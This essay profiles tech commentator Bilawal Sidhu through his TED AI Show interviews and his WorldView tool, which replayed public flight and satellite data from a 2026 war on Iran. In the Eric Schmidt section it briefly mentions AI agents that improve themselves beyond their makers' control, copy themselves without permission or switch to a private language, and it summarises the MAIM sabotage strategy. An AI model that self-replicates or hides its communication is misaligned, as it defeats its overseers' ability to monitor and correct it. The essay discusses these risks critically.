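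His doubts about AI's capabilities have held up less well. In October 2026, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves open since 1991. Whether or not this counts as genuine intelligence, few people in 2024 expected chatbots' successors to do this so soon.

Marcus still holds a narrower view. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he argued that language models alone will not reach AGI and need symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules as ordinary computer programs do. He said the big companies had quietly begun to combine the two, for example in Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. His claim has become difficult to test because leading models now routinely write and run programs as they work. Marcus can credit their successes to the symbolic part, while his opponents can credit the language model that wrote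 the program.

### The UN's plan and the military

Marcus wanted a global regulator far more ambitious than anything the United Nations proposed in 2024. The UN published its report *Governing AI for Humanity* on 19 September, and on the same day Sidhu released an interview about it with the political scientist Ian Bremmer, The TED AI Show's *The UN is speaking up about AI* (2024). Bremmer had helped to write the plan. He was one of the 39 experts on the UN's advisory body, according to *Can the UN get the world to agree on AI safety*, from his own media company, GZERO Media.

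The case for the plan was that a handful of technology companies were deciding what AI could do, while most of the world had no say. In *The UN Is Speaking Up About AI*, Bremmer and Sidhu (2024) discussed UN Secretary-General António Guterres's view that climate change and disruptive technologies, especially AI, were the two global problems with the least adequate governance. Carme Artigas, co-chair of the advisory body, argued that no country could manage AI's harms alone, as GZERO Media reported. Earlier efforts to govern AI had come mainly from rich countries. According to the report, 118 countries had joined none of the seven international AI governance initiatives it covered.

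It mainly proposed an international scientific panel to assess AI's capabilities and risks, and a regular meeting where governments would discuss policy. It also recommended a fund and a training network for poorer countries, an exchange for technical standards, common principles for data, and a small AI office within the UN. It did not recommend an agency that could inspect or punish companies.

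In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created both of the main bodies, a 40-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue's first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over the objections of the United States, which had told the UN that it rejected global governance of AI. The panel must avoid telling governments what to do, and the dialogue cannot bind them. Poorer countries have gained a place in the discussion, but the companies Bremmer was worried about have no new obligations.

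Both bodies also leave out military AI, which Sidhu discussed with Kathleen Fisher in the episode *How AI is changing national security* on 5 November 2024. Fisher ran the office that oversees most of DARPA's work on AI. She explained how her team tries to understand the state of AI around the world, and she and Sidhu discussed how to benefit from the technology while dealing with its problems. TED's summary mentions weapons and stealth technology.

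Fisher's office was also working on some of the dangers other guests had described. The Cipher Brief's *DARPA's Focus on 'Manipulated Media' Lays Out Technology for Combatting Disinformation* covered an earlier podcast in which Fisher brought up manipulated media, the problem that concerned Gregory. The office was looking for AI secure enough to use on national security missions, where the unreliability Marcus complained of in chatbots would be much more dangerous.

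## What does Sidhu think about AI's dangers and promise?

Sidhu is enthusiastic about AI, especially AI that understands physical places. The danger he repeatedly raises in his own remarks is surveillance. After interviewing Toner, he also concluded that technology companies need some outside rules. He does not appear to have taken a public position on existential risk, a pause in AI development or any particular AI law, though he may have done so in his newsletter, which had 105 issues by mid-2026, according to Reletter's *Map the World*.

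### Maps that machines can read

Sidhu gave his clearest account of what excites him in January 2025, in the last episode of The TED AI Show. His guest, Brian McClendon, worked at Niantic, the company behind Pokémon Go, a phone game that places virtual creatures in real streets and parks. Niantic had invited players to scan local landmarks and was using the scans to build a map for machines. When a phone sends a picture of its surroundings, the system works out where the phone is and which way it is pointing. GPS is too imprecise for this. Sidhu said that with an error of five metres and 30 degrees, a virtual object will rarely appear where it belongs.

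McClendon wanted to go further and train a single model on hundreds of billions of photos that could work in places nobody had scanned. If trained on the fronts of enough churches, it might predict what the back of another one looks like. Sidhu called this "the foundational substrate connecting our digital and physical worlds". He had no doubt that glasses that overlay digital information on the wearer's view would eventually replace phones, and he hoped they would reconnect people with the places around them.

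Spatial intelligence was still Sidhu's priority in May 2026. While others were discussing AI agents after Google's annual developer conference, he told his newsletter readers that Google DeepMind had quietly released what might be the year's most consequential work in the field.

In the same podcast episode, he and McClendon discussed who would see the pictures. McClendon expected many models to become small enough to run on a phone, so that most of what a user's camera records would never leave the phone. Sidhu compared this to how Android phones can identify a song without sending the sound to Google, and called it "a huge win for privacy and user control".

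He was right that a company cannot misuse a photo it never receives. But running the model on the phone protects the phone's owner, not the other people in front of the camera. Both men also looked forward to AI that could beat the best players of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a Street View picture was taken. Neither mentioned that a stranger could use such software to find out where someone took a family photo, without any data leaving the stranger's phone.

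Sidhu asked to what extent Niantic had designed its games to collect map data. McClendon replied that the map was a side effect of making the games better. Sidhu accepted this answer and later praised Niantic for turning millions of players into "a global mapping party". He did not ask whether the players had understood that their scans would help Niantic sell services to other businesses.

### The interview with Eric Schmidt

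Three months later Sidhu interviewed a guest with much darker expectations, Eric Schmidt, who had been Google's chief executive for ten years and had since worked with the American military. They spoke at TED's Vancouver conference on 11 April 2025 (TED, *The AI Revolution Is Underhyped*, 2025).

Schmidt thought most people underrated AI because they still judged it by ChatGPT, which had impressed them by writing well. According to the transcript in Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, he considered planning the more important advance. Newer models try an approach, go back and try another, and they can spend 15 minutes on one research question. He expected chains of AI agents, programs that pursue a goal with little supervision, to eventually run every process in a business. He also saw two obstacles. By one calculation, the United States needed another 90 gigawatts of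 electricity, about as much as 90 nuclear power plants produce. He also thought AI could not yet take a pattern from one field and apply it in another, as great scientists do. That second obstacle looks smaller after the mathematical proofs of 2026.

Sidhu first challenged Schmidt about those agents. At the same conference earlier that week, Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of modern AI, had urged companies to stop developing systems that act autonomously. Sidhu pointed out that the companies, and apparently Schmidt, wanted to build exactly such systems next, and asked what the right decision was.

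Schmidt called Bengio's concerns legitimate but said that stopping "doesn't really work" in a global market. He preferred to watch the systems and unplug any that improve themselves in ways their makers cannot control, get direct access to weapons, or copy themselves elsewhere without permission. He said that people should also switch off agents if they drop English for a language of their own, because nobody could tell what they were doing.

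Sidhu did not pursue a gap in Schmidt's answer. If competition makes it impossible to stop building agents, it will also make a company reluctant to unplug its best one, particularly when a rival might not do the same. Schmidt did not say who would give the order to unplug an agent.

He did say that the two had talked about the need for guardrails and that Sidhu agreed with him, and Sidhu did not object. This is the closest thing in the interview to a statement of Sidhu's position on AI safety, but it is second-hand, and vague because almost everyone in the debate favours guardrails of some kind.

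Sidhu then asked about AI's military uses. Schmidt said Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires a human in the loop, and called that a line "we can't cross". The directive is looser than he suggested. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not ban weapons that select their own targets.

### The race to superintelligence

In the interview, Schmidt told an alarming story in which Sidhu was the good guy and Schmidt was the villain. Both are trying to build superintelligence, and Sidhu is six months ahead. His lead will keep growing because his company is about to have a million AI programmers, and each system they build will help improve the next. The villain sees that he will never catch up and that the winner will be able to destroy him. He tries to steal the code, then to plant spies, then to tamper with the model. When those attempts fail, he bombs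 the data centre. Schmidt said that people were already discussing pre-emptive attacks of this kind, and that the problem would probably arrive in about five years.

Schmidt had published a longer version the month before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) called the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In the paper, the threat of sabotage deters governments from trying to build superintelligence, because each knows that its rivals would wreck the attempt. The paper does not advocate attacks, and it treats bombing as a last resort after covert sabotage and hacking. On stage, Schmidt described how the situation could escalate to bombing but left out most of the reasons why it might never happen.

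Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would continue to keep relations stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI companies may become very good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, partly with AI's help. Missiles would then be the only threat left, and a government would have to decide whether to risk a war over a rival's computers. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They think governments will be tempted to sabotage each other in any case, so it is more useful to ask how to make that temptation less dangerous.

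Sidhu did not dispute the story, but he pointed out a problem with Schmidt's additional view that the United States should embrace open models. If a six-month lead could start a war, Sidhu asked, didn't releasing a model give its abilities to adversaries and speed up their progress? This was a harder question than any he had asked Meta's Ragavan Srinivasan about open models six months earlier.

The same conflict appears in Schmidt's published work. In January 2025 he wrote an article calling for American investment in open AI to compete with the Chinese company DeepSeek, Fortune (2025) reported. Two months later Hendrycks and colleagues, including Schmidt, criticised a hands-off strategy in which American companies would openly release the weights of their most advanced models.

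Schmidt called this one of the "wicked hard problems". He said Google and science had both relied on open software, but he did not know what would happen when a dangerous open model reached the next Osama bin Laden. He said the industry consensus was that open models were not yet dangerous on a national or global scale, but might become so. This suggests that his two positions could be reconciled by releasing models while they are weak and stopping before they are dangerous. He did not say where the limit lay or who would enforce it on China, which he expected to lead in open models.

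### Preventing "1984"

Sidhu next described a "weird tension" in AI safety, that the way to prevent "1984" often sounds a lot like "1984". To keep terrorists from misusing AI, a government might have to check everyone's identity and monitor how they use it, and so build a surveillance state by accident. He had raised a similar worry with Toner about controlling open models.

Schmidt answered that he was committed to individual freedom and that proof of identity need not reveal much. A person could prove online that they are human without giving a name. Sidhu gave the technical term, a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical way to prove a statement is true without revealing anything else.

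Such proofs would help a website keep out automated accounts, but they don't address the danger in Sidhu's question, because a terrorist is human and would pass the test. Catching that person would require monitoring what people ask the AI to do, which is the surveillance Sidhu was worried about. He moved on to AI's benefits without resolving the problem.

Schmidt's hopes for AI included a tutor for every child in the child's own language, medical help for overworked village health workers, and the end of many diseases. He wondered why nobody had built the tutor, since the technology worked, and guessed that there was no money in it. Sidhu asked what people would do all day if things went well and AI took over most paid work. He included self-improving AI in this good future, without mentioning that Schmidt had just named uncontrolled self-improvement as a reason to shut AI down. When Schmidt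 teased him that he must favour a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, Sidhu laughed it off with "No, no, no", which shouldn't be taken as a considered view on welfare.

### WorldView

In February 2026 Sidhu built his own surveillance tool, WorldView, which runs in a web browser and shows live aircraft, satellites and traffic cameras on a 3D model of the world's cities. According to Stackforce, he made the prototype in about three days by instructing several AI agents that wrote the code.

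Nearly everything in it was already public. Aircraft broadcast their positions by radio, and volunteers around the world collect and share the signals. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so software can calculate their positions from public measurements. Some cities put their traffic cameras online. Sidhu combined these sources and added filters that imitate night vision, thermal cameras and old monitors, as posters noted in *WorldView*, a discussion on the Privacy Guides forum.

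Sidhu argued that governments had long been able to combine such data, and that what was new was access, since one person with a few coding agents could now do it too. He described the project as "sousveillance aesthetics". Sousveillance is when ordinary people watch those who usually watch them. "Aesthetics" is an important qualification, because a night-vision filter makes a traffic camera look like a spy's equipment without revealing anything more.

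Excited viewers declared that Sidhu had made obsolete Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces and companies. Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, replied publicly. According to Sidhu's summary in the video *Ex-Google PM Builds God's Eye to Monitor Iran in 4D* (2026), Lonsdale said that Palantir's advantage was in connecting large defence systems securely and working with classified data. Sidhu called this "absolutely true". It does not contradict his own argument, since he had never claimed to have Palantir's data.

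The video was about the war that began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Watching the news that Saturday, Sidhu realised he already had the tools to follow it. He set a large group of AI agents to save every public signal they could find before websites deleted it, then replayed the attack minute by minute on a globe. In the replay, GPS interference rises before the first strike. Airliners turn back, though a Turkish Airlines flight and one other carry on. Iran's airspace closes, followed by Iraq's, Kuwait's and others in the Gulf, and planes circle while their crews work out where to go. Later the tankers leave the Strait of Hormuz.

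Sidhu was proudest of the satellites. Chinese, Russian, American and commercial ones, including an American spy satellite called Topaz, passed over Iran around the time of the first strike. He guessed that some were recording the targets beforehand and others the damage afterwards. Bit Rebels' *Ex-Google PM Builds Real-Time God’s Eye To Track Iran In 4D* repeated the idea but warned that independent checks of such events usually take hours or days.

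The guess may be right, but the replay is weak evidence for it. Imaging satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about every 95 minutes, and there are so many that some will pass over Iran on any morning, with or without a war. WorldView shows where a satellite was, but not whether its camera was on or where the camera was pointing. Sidhu did not offer a replay of an ordinary Saturday, which would have been a useful comparison.

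Sidhu said he found the replay "more compelling than any journalistic coverage" of the attack. It shows the order of events very clearly, but much less of what happened on the ground. Sidhu mentioned debris falling on civilian areas in the Gulf but said nothing about people killed in Iran. He narrated much of the replay as entertainment, saying the airliners that kept flying were like a reckless video-game character.

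### Who gains from wider access?

Some of WorldView fits the idea of sousveillance well. Amateur astronomers track spy satellites whose orbits governments do not publish, and WorldView shows them on a globe, so the public can see a little of who is watching from above. But military crews can switch off their transmitters, and Sidhu acknowledged that some spy satellites were missing or appeared only at their last known positions. The most powerful people can therefore often avoid appearing in WorldView, unlike the least powerful, such as someone walking past a traffic camera.

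Sidhu's argument about access also weakens his position on privacy. If the capability is old, the time and skill it took to use it used to protect most people. Toner had made a similar point to him about facial recognition. A tool that lets a journalist follow a general's plane in an afternoon also helps a stalker, even if each of its sources is harmless alone.

The harshest criticism came from a Canadian political blog. *Bilawal Sidhu's God's Eye View* (2026) grouped WorldView with Palantir and AI that picks military targets, and called them a new form of digital colonialism that puts Western efficiency above human rights, privacy and national sovereignty. The comparison goes too far, because there is no sign that anyone has used WorldView to choose a target. The complaint about sovereignty is stronger, because Sidhu's map marked parts of Iran as areas of interest, and the people living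 there had no say in who watched them or why.

The same war offers better evidence of what wider access does, though from commercial satellite photographs rather than WorldView. These photographs helped reporters check what governments said. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that CNN used them to show a smoking operations centre in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon gave details of the strike. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, described how the BBC used images from the company Planet to examine the missile strikes on a primary school in Minab and the military base beside it.

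Iran also used such commercial images, along with others that probably came from China and Russia, to target American facilities in the Gulf, according to The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury*. Days before the war, a Chinese AI company with fewer than 200 employees posted pictures of American fighter jets in Israel and of bases across the region, with exact locations, according to NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell*.

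Wider access therefore corrected an imbalance by letting reporters contradict the Pentagon and a weaker army see a stronger one. It also let more groups watch, including some with missiles. But that access could be withdrawn. CJR reported that a satellite company popular with journalists had cut off its images of the Middle East indefinitely. Public data of the kind Sidhu uses is harder to withdraw all at once because it comes from many sources, but an airline regulator or a city could still cut off the data it provides.

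WorldView was not open to the public when Sidhu made this argument. Some posters on the Privacy Guides forum complained that he had not linked to it, and one suspected him of holding it back to keep people's attention. He promised to open it in April 2026 and presented it as a step towards a larger product, SpatialOS. It is unclear whether he opened it then, or how far SpatialOS had progressed by the end of the year.

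Who eventually pays for WorldView will matter to the argument. Sidhu said that journalists and amateur investigators wanted it, and that founders of defence companies had asked to partner with him because its graphics were far ahead of what the American military was buying. Hedge funds were also interested, according to Stackforce. If WorldView mainly served armies and investors, it would strengthen people who already monitor a great deal. Sidhu has not said publicly which offers, if any, he accepted.

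Sidhu is enthusiastic about AI, and through his investing and consulting he stands to gain if people adopt it quickly. That is a reason to check his claims about its benefits, though his interest in 3D maps goes back to his years at Google, before he had any of these roles. His work for TED is weaker evidence of his opinions. He helped choose the technology speakers for its 2026 conference, but a curator may invite people because their ideas are interesting, even if he thinks they are wrong.
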